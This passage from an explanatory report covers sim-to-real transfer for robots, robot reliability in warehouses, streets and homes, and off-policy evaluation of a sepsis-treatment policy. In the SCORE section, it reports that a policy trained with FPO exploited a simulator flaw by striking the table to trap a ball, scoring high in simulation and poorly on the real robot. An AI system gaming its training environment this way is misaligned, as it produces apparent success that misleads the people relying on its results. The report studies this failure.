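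Many developers mix simulated and real recordings. *Physical AI* cites a study of tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid in which adding simulated data improved performance on the real robots by an average of 38%. In a study of pushing objects, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers collected more real data too.

In this field, "zero-shot" usually means that the policy was not trained on the real robot. The engineers may still have used real measurements to tune the simulator or real scans to build the scene.

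### A hand, a drone and legs

OpenAI had already taught a robotic hand to turn a block by training it only in simulation. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) moved on to a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A standard solver program chose which face to turn next, so the robot had to learn only sensing and control.

The same commands moved the real and simulated fingers in visibly different ways, so the team began with system identification, adding tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand and adjusting it to match recordings of the real hand. They then used *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the range of each simulated property as the policy improves. Tests suggested that the policy used its memory to adapt to the conditions of each attempt.

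*Physical AI* reports that in ten trials, the hand succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 face rotations, but only twice on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. It would fail 80% of the time on the hardest cubes if it completed each rotation 94% of the time and couldn't recover from a mistake. With so few trials, its true success rate on these cubes could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. The hand also had a lot of help with sensing, since a motion-capture system tracked its fingertips and sensors inside the cube measured the angle of each face.

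*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that uses only its own camera and motion sensors. Swift raced against three human champions on a track with seven gates, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

Swift's policy trained for 50 minutes on one workstation, in a simulator detailed enough to include the battery's falling voltage. The team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and measured how much the drone's acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction, and how much its estimated position differed from its true position. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.

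To test how much this correction mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with other methods in more realistic simulations. Neither a policy without the correction nor one trained with domain randomisation could finish a lap once the aerodynamics or the position estimates became realistic. They point out that the comparison was unfair, since only Swift had used real data, a minute of well-chosen measurements. When they gave the other methods the same data on position errors, those methods did better, but only Swift reliably finished the track.

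Swift shows that a machine can beat human champions in a physical sport. But drone racing shares many of the features that make games easier for machines, including a fixed course, a clear way to win and no objects to handle. Swift had a map of the track and relied on the track looking the same as it had in training. It had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can carry on if their drone still flies. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and another four from hitting its opponent's drone, which it couldn't detect.

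Walking is now the skill that most routinely carries over from simulation to hardware. *Physical AI* reports that policies for legged robots regularly work on hardware after training entirely in simulation, with randomised physics and learned models of the motors. A four-legged robot can learn to walk in minutes in a fast simulator.

Figure applies the same approach to a humanoid, whose balance controller trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The controller is a fairly small network, with 10 million parameters, that learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A separate network uses cameras and touch sensors to set target positions for the limbs and fingers. Figure's four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher is therefore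 evidence that simulated practice can teach balance, but not that it can teach a hand to hold a plate. The company doesn't say how often the robot completes the job.

### How far scores fall

To measure the gap directly, researchers have to run the same policy in simulation and on hardware. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, October 2026) did this with a cheap 3D-printed arm and a simulated copy of it. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Four of the five systems were vision-language-action models trained for these tasks only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and left the grasping to one of the four models, Galaxea 0.5. Each system attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table.

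| System | Simulated success | Real success | Drop (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

Every system did worse on the real arm, but their order stayed the same, which is useful to a developer choosing between two policies. The simulator was much less reliable for estimating the gap between systems. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T by 11 points in simulation and by 29 on the real arm. The order of the last two systems is also uncertain, since they were only one success apart on the real arm.

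Success fell partly because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The simulator also made many of the larger objects too small. Weighing and measuring the objects could correct both errors, at least for one table, but this would be harder in a family kitchen with hundreds of objects.

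A simulator that ranks one set of policies correctly may still rank another set wrongly. Hickok cites a re-test of SIMPLER, an earlier simulator for comparing robot policies, in which the simulator's rankings agreed only weakly with new trials on real robots. His own test used only rigid objects in one room.

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, July 2026) reports a far larger drop, without using a robot. The researchers trained DQN to play Breakout with direct access to the game, then made it play from images taken by a camera pointed at a screen. In a third version, it also had to press keys on an emulated keyboard while the game ran at normal speed. Scores are on the usual Atari scale, where random play is 0 and an average human player is 1.

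| Where the program trained | Training time | Direct access | Camera only | Camera and keyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct access | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Camera only | 8.2 days | – | 0.65 | – |
| Camera and keyboard | 19.1 days | – | – | 0.49 |

The rules of Breakout were identical in all three versions, so faulty physics can't explain the collapse. In the camera-only version, the game also waited for the program to move. Slight blur, dimmer colours and distortion, which would hardly bother a person, reduced a program from more than ten times the human score to nearly random play. Training with the camera didn't make the programs robust either. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped part of the image up by five pixels, both camera-trained programs fell to about 0.02.

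The experiment used standard DQN without domain randomisation or any of the other remedies. It therefore shows how bad an observation mismatch can be if engineers do nothing about it, but is weak evidence about a robot whose developers have varied the images in training. Training with the camera and keyboard instead of in simulation took about 60 times as long for the same ten million steps, and the resulting program still played at half the human level.

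### Practising without learning the simulator's mistakes

A robot might learn useful skills in a flawed simulator if something stopped it from exploiting the flaws. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) present such a method, SCORE, in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They tested it on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, in eight tasks that included screwing in a light bulb and picking up a credit card.

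SCORE starts with a policy that has learned from human demonstrations on the real robot. This policy turns an observation $o$ and a list of random numbers $z$ into an action, so different values of $z$ produce different ways of doing the task. The researchers leave this policy unchanged and train a second network in simulation to choose $z$, along with a small correction $a_r$:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(o, z) + a_r$$

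The second network can select the faster or more precise movements that the original policy sometimes makes, but it can't produce a completely different movement that works only in the simulator.

The table gives average success rates over the eight tasks. The simulated tests generally used a wider range of starting positions than the real ones, so the methods should be compared within a column.

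| Method | Limit on what it can learn in simulation | Simulated success | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | no simulated practice | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | none | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | a penalty for departing from the demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual RL | small corrections to the original policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | a choice among the original policy's actions, plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

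Practice with FPO and RialTo greatly improved results in simulation but made the real robot perform worse. In a task of pushing a ball into a goal, FPO learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that the simulator's contact model allowed. It succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 20% in reality, while SCORE succeeded 50% of the time in the same simulation and 60% on the real robot. The simulated scores therefore ranked the two methods in the wrong order, which limits how far the stable ranking in SO-101 Bench can generalise. The policies in that benchmark had learned from demonstrations, so they had no chance to exploit the simulator's errors.

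The paper's title needs qualifying because only the improvement stage uses no real experience. The original policies learned from 90 to 170 real demonstrations per task, 890 in all. The final tests were small, with 8 to 24 real trials per task.

SCORE's success depends on what those demonstrations contain. It picked up a cube 40% of the time when all the demonstrations were clean, and every time after the researchers replaced some of them with demonstrations of mistakes and recoveries, even though the policy it started from was no better. In another test, simulated practice adapted a bottle-grasping policy to a carrot, raising success from 22% to 67%. A cup-grasping policy couldn't adapt because it had never learned to pinch. Simulated practice of this kind makes a robot much better at using movements it already has, but the robot has to learn new movements some other way.

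### Why walking transfers better than clearing a table

According to *Physical AI*, standard models of rigid bodies connected by joints are accurate enough for most walking and for moving rigid objects. Cloth, cables and food change shape, so they need more complicated models. Even a perfect method for calculating how a towel folds would need that particular towel's stiffness and friction.

Contact is difficult to simulate even between hard objects. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators replace all this with simpler rules to run fast. MuJoCo, the simulator OpenAI used for its robot hand, lets objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart as if they were springy. The overlap is harmless in many tasks, but it can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real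 part would jam.

Clutter multiplies these errors. Pulling one fork out of a pile shifts the others, and a small error in simulating the first contact changes which forks touch next. After a few steps, the simulated pile may look nothing like the real one.

Walking involves contact too, so contact alone can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a walking robot can usually recover from a small slip with its next step, while a robot that has dropped a glass can't undo the mistake. A walking robot also uses the same feet, which engineers can measure once, on mostly firm ground, whereas a hand encounters a new object every few seconds, with its own weight and friction.

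Changes in appearance were enough to ruin an agent's play in Breakout, but for robots, appearance now seems easier to deal with than physics. Developers can easily vary colours and lighting or build scenes from photographs. *Physical AI* reports that policies trained only on images of such reconstructed scenes succeeded 86% of the time on real hardware, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. In the study of pushing objects, more accurate physics helped more than more realistic images.

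Robots can still learn to handle objects in simulation, even when the contact is difficult, as in the Rubik's cube and SCORE's tasks. *Physical AI* also reports that a model with the same design as Physical Intelligence's π0, pretrained on 630,000 simulated recordings, matched the original, which had learned largely from real robots. But such results are strongest for tasks like grasping, where success depends mainly on the shapes and positions of objects. For tasks that depend on contact forces, someone has to calibrate the simulator with real measurements, so part of the data shortage remains.

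AI systems may reduce the work of building simulators. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes and wrote programs to do 18 tasks in them. Ten of the programs worked in simulation, and eight of those also worked on real robots. In a harder test, nine AI systems had to rebuild a scene from video so that the task in it could be done. The best managed this 25.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions with human help. Astra managed only 10.7%, although it reproduced the shapes of objects more accurately than any of the others. Tasks can also depend on physical properties such as the stiffness of a drawer, which usually can't be measured without pulling the drawer.

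## How reliable are robots in warehouses, streets and homes?

A laboratory test can show that a robot has a skill, but a customer also needs to know how often it will fail. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined this for 14 tasks. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow a script or a remote operator. For each task, they gave the best robot of any shape one of five ratings.

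| Rating | Meaning | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
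| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value | picking and placing warehouse items; navigating underwater |

Rivière and Denain concluded that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. Speed matters less because robots can work longer hours. They typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's speed does as much as a person does in eight hours.

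Turning a key shows the difference between a demonstration and a dependable skill. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test chores said he had expected this task to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did it with cameras alone, after more training demonstrations, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. This is evidence against Brooks's view that dexterous work needs touch. But Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots averaged only about 52% success across the chores. The robot also lined up its key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock.

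The survey dates from February 2026, and at least one of its ratings is now too low. In the autumn, the start-up Sunday put laundry-folding robots into 20 homes, which meets the definition of a pilot. Part of the reasoning about taking out rubbish may also be out of date. Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could remove a bag from an indoor bin. Two months later, Ai, Amin and colleagues reported in *π0.7* that Physical Intelligence's new model can take out a rubbish bag without training for that job, though the full task also includes closing the bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin. Tidying a bedroom has had a much bigger test since February, but the success rates were too low to justify a higher rating.

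### Warehouses

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. According to Rivière and Denain, it handles things as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

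A warehouse robot that handles 5,000 items a day fails 50 times a day at 99% reliability and five times at 99.9%. If an employee needs a minute to sort out each failure, 50 failures take less than an hour, so one person can look after several robots. Vulcan works this way, calling for a person when it can't handle an item.

The companies have also simplified the work. Vulcan operates in a zone that people don't enter, and it can barely move sideways or up and down. An employee has to bring Stretch to the container. The objects vary widely, but the task never changes, and the owner can redesign the building around the robots. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots.

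The effect of the setting is clearest when the skill stays the same. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, even though the cables twist and sag. But no robot has attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where there is little room and the robot's arm blocks its view.

Laundry shows a similar difference. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks. In December 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026) reported that a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics had folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without help. The company puts its success rate at 99.5%. Household laundry is more varied. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with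 T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% with harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain therefore kept laundry at "validated in lab" even though DYNA already had paying customers.

### Streets

Self-driving cars have been tested in an open domain for longer than any other robot. Google began testing them on public roads in 2009. Its project became Waymo, which launched a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. It took nine years to launch a paid service and eleven to open a driverless one to the public, at first in a single area with wide roads and good weather. In February 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

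Waymo also said that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own comparison, and it depends on an estimate of how often people crash on similar roads. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to explain such a large difference.

Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at the national average one would expect only one or two deaths over the distance Waymo reported. If a system gets through $n$ trials without a failure, the highest failure rate $f$ that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is given by

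$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than the average driver. By the same rule, a kitchen robot would have to handle 300 glasses without breaking one to show that it breaks fewer than 1 in 100.

Driverless cars also get a lot of help. Streets have lanes, signs and traffic laws, and Waymo maps each area in detail before offering rides there. In unclear situations, a car can send a request for guidance to remote staff, although it continues to drive itself. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests for remote staff to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

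A worse failure had happened in the same city in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, so the car then tried to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about six metres. Situations like these are so rare in ordinary driving that millions of miles of it did little to prepare either company's cars.

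In most other ways, driving is easier than housework. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. A car doesn't have to handle objects, and it can usually slow down or stop when it can't interpret a situation.

### Homes that the robot has never entered

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes one of the first serious tests of housework in unfamiliar homes. Wheeled robots had to put dishes in the sink, make beds and clear bedroom floors. The model had trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web.

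In one test, people asked the robot to put particular objects in a drawer, including kinds of object missing from its training data. It succeeded with 94% of these unfamiliar objects. A version of the model trained without the web data succeeded with 74%, and one trained without the recordings of stationary robots in many other homes succeeded with 31%. Much of the model's success in new places therefore depended on data from robots unlike the one it was controlling.

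Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes in the training data. Performance rose steadily as homes were added, and at about 100 homes it came close to that of a model trained on data from the test homes. At that point, few failures were due to the home being new to the robot, but both models still made frequent mistakes.

Ai and colleagues report that the company's π0.7, from April 2026, could fold a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert operators did the first time they controlled that robot for the job. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it hadn't trained to do, if a person talked it through the steps. The developers then used this coaching to train the part of the system that picks the next step, so that the robot could do the whole job alone.

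Like π∗0.6, π0.7 learns from labelled attempts, including bad ones, but its labels are more detailed. They give each recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the developers can ask for a fast, high-quality attempt at run time. This is a small step towards goals that change from one evening to the next, but a user's request for quiet would need recordings labelled for noise.

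### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a larger test with its humanoid. Adcock (2026), who runs the company, announced on 17 September 2026 that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot to work there "without any new training". The robot used Helix 2.5, a model trained first on Figure's videos of people and then on robot tasks.

Figure did not train the robot further for the 30 homes, but had already trained it elsewhere to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, according to 박 (2026) in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. It used a separate version of the model for each task and left that version unchanged across all the homes. The test was zero-shot for homes and objects but not for tasks. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes, and Figure brought the toys, towels and bedding after checking that none of them appeared in the task training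 data.

Before each trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels or messed up the bed, without following a set arrangement. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a job. It also failed if it ran out of time (one minute per toy, three per towel) or if a person had to step in for safety. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind.

Figure compared two policies with the same design and task data, one pretrained on human data and the other started from random parameters. The last column of the table is calculated from Figure's results and gives the success rate per item that would produce the overall result if all items were equally hard and independent of each other.

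| Task | What counts as success | Without human data | With human data | Implied rate per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying toys | all 13–15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| Folding towels | all four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Making a bed | two pillows and two duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |
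| All tasks | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

Figure's text gives the total without human data as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. With either percentage, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

The 56% is itself an estimate. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate over $n$ independent trials, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.564 \pm 0.047$$

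so the true rate for this mix of tasks would be between about 52% and 61%. But the trials weren't fully independent. There were about 14 in each home, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery table could spoil several of them. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to between 49% and 64%. It also covers only homes like these. The reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

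爱范儿 reports that no test task made up more than 1.9% of the human data, so the model had not simply specialised in one task, such as folding towels. But that share could still be a lot of data, since 1.9% of just one day's uploads to Figure's collection would be around 800 hours.

Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of Figure's previous model, Helix 02, with half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where it was tested. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with what Physical Intelligence found when it varied the number of homes. Robots now seem to do simple chores almost as reliably in a new home as in one they trained in, and most of their failures in a new home would also happen in a familiar one.

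This weakens the conclusion that transfer is the main bottleneck, at least for laundry and tidying, which Rivière and Denain already treated as partial exceptions. They list harder kinds of transfer that were still untested in February, such as loading a nearly full dishwasher or cleaning plates with dried food on them. π0.7's air fryer test is a first result with an unfamiliar appliance.

### From one step to a whole job

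Robots that are about equally reliable can have very different headline success rates if one is scored on each object and the other on clearing every object. π0.5 put away 94% of unfamiliar objects, while Helix 2.5 tidied all the toys in 40% of trials. But a robot that succeeds with 94% of objects will clear a full set of 14 only 42% of the time. The tasks and robots were different, so this doesn't prove that the two models are equally good. Still, a buyer can learn little from a success rate without knowing how success was defined.

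If a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its failures, the chance of finishing the job is

$$\left[\,1-(1-p)(1-r)\,\right]^n$$

If $r$ is zero, the result is the same as in the earlier calculation: a robot with 99% success per step finishes 61% of its 50-step jobs. If it can repair nine failures out of ten, it finishes 95%. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. Helix 2.5 can recover from some failures. In one of Figure's videos, it missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It was also slow, taking over five minutes to fold four towels.

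Sunday's wheeled robot Memo has much better figures for a narrower job, folding clothes. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) describes Memo's training, in which volunteers did chores in gloves whose shape and sensors closely match the robot's hands, and the robot then practised on its own. In July 2026, Sunday reported that Memo had successfully folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%.

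极客公园 warns against comparing Memo's 99.1% directly with Figure's 62% for towels, because Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold four in a row 96% of the time, which reduces the gap but doesn't close it. Figure's robot also had to put the towels in a basket, so the tasks still differ somewhat in difficulty.

Tony Zhao, Sunday's co-founder, has cited this difference to criticise Figure, arguing that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that a family can't leave a robot alone with children and pets if it fails almost half the time. He also complains that most companies' videos don't show how many attempts they took. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, but a company could make such a video even if most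 attempts failed. Sunday has proposed that companies state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place.

### The person behind the robot

Some home robots depend heavily on human help, which is easy to miss in a demonstration. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or about $500 a month. When the company opened orders in October 2025, it told buyers they could book an employee to steer NEO remotely through chores it couldn't do on its own. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot around that time saw only chores done by a remote operator. Rivière and Denain judged that NEO did not appear autonomous in its demonstration of watering plants.

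Nobody will buy a robot until it is useful, and teleoperation lets 1X's robot do some housework from the first day. Each session also produces recordings for training. But the owner has to let a stranger look around the house through the robot's cameras, and 1X has to pay an employee for the time. The service therefore becomes cheap only if the robot soon needs much less help.

Sunday has published figures on how reliably its robot Memo folds clothes in homes. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo spent several weeks in 20 homes that were new to it, chosen from a waiting list. It handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions, and no hardware broke. Remote operators were involved for 0.2% of the working time, and each intervention lasted less than three minutes on average.

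If each session lasted an hour, 0.2% would be only about 15 minutes of help in total, or at least five interventions. In principle, one operator could support up to 500 robots, though the San Francisco power cut shows why a company would need more staff than that. The 0.2% covers only one kind of chore, and it doesn't measure how well Memo folded, because a robot can finish a bad fold without help.

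Commercial cleaning robots also still need some human help. Loki Robotics says its robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that people had to operate them remotely in many unusual situations.

### What a failure costs

A robot's failure rate matters only in combination with how often it acts and how much harm each failure does. If it performs $n$ actions a day, fails at a fraction $f$ of them and does harm $c$ each time, the expected harm per day is

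$$n \times f \times c$$

Memo handled about 15 garments per session. At a failure rate of 0.9% per garment, roughly one session in eight would include a badly folded item, which someone could refold in seconds. A robot with the same failure rate that handled 20 glasses a day would break one every five or six days on average, which few families would put up with.

Robots work well in some places that seem very hostile. Rivière and Denain note that underwater vehicles inspect pipes and cables commercially, and that the helicopter Ingenuity flew 72 times on Mars without a pilot. Small errors in position rarely matter in open water or thin air. In a warehouse, the owner arranges the setting and keeps an employee nearby, so most failures are easy to deal with. Cooking is harder for robots because kitchens differ and a burnt sauce or a fire can't be undone.

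Companies also choose where to sell their robots, so the pattern partly reflects which jobs pay. A robot that inspects underwater pipes replaces expensive divers, while one that waters plants saves its owner a few minutes. But a lack of household demand can't be the obstacle, since cleaning and mowing robots already sell widely. Rivière and Denain expect a large market for a $20,000 robot that can do laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability. That threshold is reasonable for handling towels but would be far too low for anything breakable.

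Zhao once asked why Figure showed its robot handling only plastic tableware, according to 极客公园. Adcock replied with a video of it handling glass, but one video can't show how often the robot breaks something.

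## Does the same gap appear in high-stakes decision support?

A system that advises a doctor or a military commander reads text and numbers, and a person carries out the decision. If robots struggled only because touch and movement are hard, AI advisers should do much better than robots.

A program that advises people in a hospital or a crisis faces many of the same problems as a robot working in a kitchen. It can't learn by making millions of mistakes on patients, and nobody can replay a war. Its advice also changes the situation that prompted it. If an alarm warns of an infection and a nurse gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the alarm will look false in the records. People also disagree about the goal, even in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin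 to fail. Doctors traditionally aimed for the same minimum blood pressure in every patient. It is becoming clear that one target doesn't suit everybody, and doctors still debate which treatments to use to reach it.

An AI adviser has two advantages over a robot. It usually has seconds or minutes to answer, far longer than a robot has to catch a slipping glass, and a person can reject bad advice before it does harm. But that person can also ignore good advice or leave out an important fact, so the model isn't always the cause of a poor result.

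### The AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis often give fluids through a drip, and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both raise blood pressure, and too much of either can do harm. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses:

1. They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps, with 48 measurements per step.
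2. They sorted the measurements into 750 groups of similar readings and treated each group as a state.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions.
4. Using 80% of the records, they counted how often each action led from one state to another, and ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

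The counts in step 4 are a simple world model, and step 5 plans with it. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times with different groupings and used the remaining Boston records to choose the best policy. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. For this test they counted deaths in hospital, because these records didn't cover 90 days.

On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' decisions had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doctors happened to give about the recommended doses had the lowest death rate.

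### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

No doctor in the study followed the AI Clinician's advice. Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened from records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. A common method gives each patient $i$ a weight, which is larger if the new policy would have been likely to make the same choices as the doctor:

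$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $G_i$ is the patient's return, and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the new policy. If doctors gave a certain dose to one in five patients in a given state and the new policy would always give it, that step multiplies the weight by five.

If a policy always makes the same choice in a given state, its evaluation gives zero weight to any patient whose doctor chose differently even once. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI Clinician would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose among the other 24 actions the rest of the time. But if doctors were equally likely to choose either of two doses, a patient who got the non-recommended dose at a single step still counts about 2,400 times less than a patient who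 got the recommended one.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how badly such estimates can go wrong. They tested a sepsis model similar to the AI Clinician, and three members of the AI Clinician team, including Komorowski, were co-authors. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged about 15 hours, compared with 52 for all patients.

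The other main problem is *confounding*, which occurs when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors give more drugs to patients who seem to be in danger, and those patients die more often, so the drugs can look harmful. One evaluation method that Gottesman and colleagues tried scored a policy of never treating anyone highest, because the patients who had received neither treatment were less ill to begin with. Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which doctors had hardly ever tried, because almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died. The AI Clinician had some protection against this mistake, since it ignored rare transitions.

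The low death rate among patients who got the recommended doses is not good evidence either. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own model and found that deaths were lowest where the doctor and the model agreed. They got much the same curve for random doses and for no treatment.

They also give a rough formula for checking whether an estimated value is believable. If a share $m$ of patients die and a typical stay lasts $T$ steps, then

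$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}\,(1 - 2m)$$

The AI Clinician used a discount factor of 0.99, and 16.4% of the patients at the 128 hospitals died. With those figures, the doctors' value of 56.9 fits a reasonable stay of 16 or 17 steps. But with stays of that length, a value of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Even without discounting, it would mean a death rate of about 8%, less than half the real one. Komorowski and colleagues note that every new treatment tried in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce sepsis deaths. A flaw in the evaluation is much more likely than a benefit of this size from adjusting two existing treatments.

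Researchers can observe this kind of error directly in a simulator by running the new policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag did this with simulated sepsis patients. Off-policy evaluation overestimated the learned policy's performance, and the policy did badly when they ran it.

Komorowski and colleagues had said that their system would need clinical trials, but much of the later work was still about how to evaluate such policies from records. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) presents a method for finding policies that hold up even if the records omit something that influenced the doctors, and tests it on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) wrote that the field still faced "a severe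 evaluation challenge" and proposed a reward that also takes treatment guidelines into account.

Of the three difficulties, the AI Clinician mainly illustrates generalisation under intervention, because the records cover only doses that doctors chose. Sample efficiency matters too, since records from thousands of patients can provide an effective sample of only 25 when used to evaluate a new policy. Choosing a goal was less difficult because most people agree that survival is good, but a score based only on survival ignores how well the survivors recover.

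### The Epic sepsis alarm

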